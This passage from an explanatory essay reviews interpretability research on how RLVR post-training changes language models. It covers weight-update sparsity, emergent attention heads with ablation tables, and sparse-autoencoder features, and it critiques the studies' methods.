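It is tempting to read this as evidence that training barely touches the network. But 14 percent of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's roughly 670 billion weights is more than 90 billion. The changes were also spread fairly evenly over the layers, and in nearly every matrix they were close to full rank, meaning that they did not stay within a few directions. (Several of the models in the comparison had learned from human preferences, not from a verifier.)

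Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Networks usually run in a number format called bfloat16, which rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 percent of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 percent are unchanged after rounding. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 for its rounded value to change, but a typical step in their runs was about 0.000003. Training keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small steps can add up until they are large enough to change the rounded value.

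Weight changes accumulate over long training runs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test designed for bfloat16 and found that training left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, depending on the model. The lowest figures came from the two versions of ProRL, whose long training had changed more than 60 percent of the weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that the share of changed weights grows as training continues. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity of the changes largely disappeared. They describe this sparsity as a surface effect of updates that tend to fall in certain regions of each weight matrix.

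Different RLVR runs from the same starting model tended to change the same weights, and they mostly preserved the directions in which a weight matrix amplifies its input most. Training only the weights behind those directions worked badly, while training only small weights outside that group closely tracked ordinary RLVR. These results are consistent with RLVR adjusting a network without rebuilding it. But nobody can tell from a list of changed weights whether the network can now multiply two numbers that it couldn't multiply before.

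### Attention heads that appear after training

Other researchers report that post-training creates new internal structure. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the layer draws information from. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for the heads that matter most to a model's output on a given problem. These heads and other important parts of the network make up a circuit. The researchers called a head "emergent" if it appeared in the circuit after post-training but not before.

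Supervised fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model steadily added attention heads to the circuit, and most of them stayed. GRPO added and removed heads as the reward rose and fell, and only a small set remained at the end. A small Llama model gained many more heads under GRPO, perhaps because it started out weaker at mathematics. Park, Jeong and Kang conclude that GRPO mainly improves the use of existing pathways and does not build new ones from scratch.

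Researchers tested whether the heads matter by ablating them, which means setting their outputs to zero. They ablated about five to ten heads at a time in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0% | 26.6% | 18.6% | 66.2% |
| 1.5B, emergent heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 59.0% |
| 1.5B, heads found only in the earlier model's circuit | 30.0% | 23.3% | 12.1% | 53.0% |
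| 7B, none | 40.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| 7B, emergent heads | 53.3% | 46.6% | 35.8% | 78.3% |
| 7B, heads found only in the earlier model's circuit | 53.3% | 43.3% | 37.3% | 83.1% |

Removing the emergent heads lowered the smaller model's score on every benchmark, but removing the older heads lowered its GPQA and AMC scores more. In the larger model, removing the emergent heads raised three of the four scores. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. These models were trained on a stronger model's traces, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of a correctness reward.

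For GRPO, the researchers strengthened or weakened the emergent heads in the model as it was before training. Strengthening one group of heads by 30 percent raised the model's MATH score from 56 to 60 percent. Halving the strength of the same heads raised it to 63 percent but cut the AIME 2024 score from 13.3 to 3.3 percent. Because both changes improved the MATH score, the heads' function is hard to identify. If the AIME drop is more than noise, it is evidence against calling the heads new, because weakening them could hurt the earlier model only if it already used them.

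Training changes a network's weights but not its architecture, so every head exists in both networks. An emergent head is one whose importance has crossed a threshold, and that importance depends on the text the model is processing. Each model's circuit was identified on text in that model's own answering style. For example, the prompt might continue with "Okay, so I have this problem" for a distilled model and "To determine the" for the earlier model. Some heads may therefore have entered the circuit only because the text was different.

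### Thirteen features that were absent early on

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) makes the stronger claim that RLVR creates reasoning behaviours the base model lacks. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on MATH and applied a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features to 29 checkpoints, from step 2 to step 58. They scored each feature by how much more prominent it was on reasoning words than on other words. Thirteen features started near zero and rose throughout training.

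The paper describes four of them. One responds to "The final answer is" followed by the command that draws a box around the answer. Another responds to openings such as "Identify the condition" and "Determine the angles", a third to the phrase "we can write", and the fourth to words such as "test", "using" and "start". The paper concludes from their absence early on that training does more than reweight existing circuits.

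A simpler explanation is that the model's wording changed during training. If it seldom wrote "The final answer is" at step 2 and nearly always did at step 58, a feature that responds to those words would become more active even if the network processed them the same way throughout. Park, Jeong and Kang do not say whether they ran every checkpoint on the same text. They cite other researchers' warning that many supposed reasoning features may only track the wording of reasoning traces, and these four look like possible examples.

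The measurements have other weaknesses. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the final checkpoint, so its features describe that network best, and the base network might represent the same thing in a slightly different pattern. A score near zero does not prove that a feature was inactive, because a feature equally prominent on reasoning words and other words also scores about zero. The researchers also did not switch off the 13 features to test whether the model needs them.

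The number of new features is a poor guide to ability. When the researchers trained separate models on easy, medium and hard problems, the hard problems produced 35 features that the others did not, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. But the model trained on hard problems averaged only 31.9 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 30.9 percent for the base model and 38.1 percent for the model trained on medium problems. The researchers link a few of the 35 features to operations such as drawing an implication or introducing a hypothesis, and say most of the others are likely statistical artifacts.

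### Running both networks on the same text

Comparing what the base and trained models compute at each token of an identical trace separates a change in the network from a change in the text it writes. Venhoff and colleagues ran the trained model's traces through the base model to find where the two disagreed, and both models read the same growing text during generation. The token-replacement experiments also compare predictions from identical text, but they examine only the output. The studies of emergent heads and features don't establish that the text was the same, so their findings could reflect a new route, new operations or both. The weight comparisons don't involve any text.

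The evidence so far suggests that, when the base and trained networks read identical text, the trained network mostly uses existing operations in a new way, at least after reinforcement learning on school and competition mathematics. The two networks usually agree on the next token, and where they disagree, a general intervention is often enough to make the base network write something that works. Training may still add new operations for harder problems and for tasks that reward a model for compressing its work. In the letter-shrinking game, for example, the trained model learned to merge two replacements into one step.

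The side length in the geometry problem would be a good small test. An experimenter could run the base network on the trace up to that point and check the probability it gives to 6. If 6 is a close second to 0, the base network had probably already computed the length, and training only changed the ranking. If 6 is no more likely than any other digit, the experimenter could add a steering vector that favours careful calculation in general but doesn't encode a particular number. If the base network then produces 6, it could already do the calculation but needed the vector to trigger it. If no such vector works, and the trained network reliably produces the correct length even when the numbers in the problem change, training has most likely added a calculation to the forward pass.
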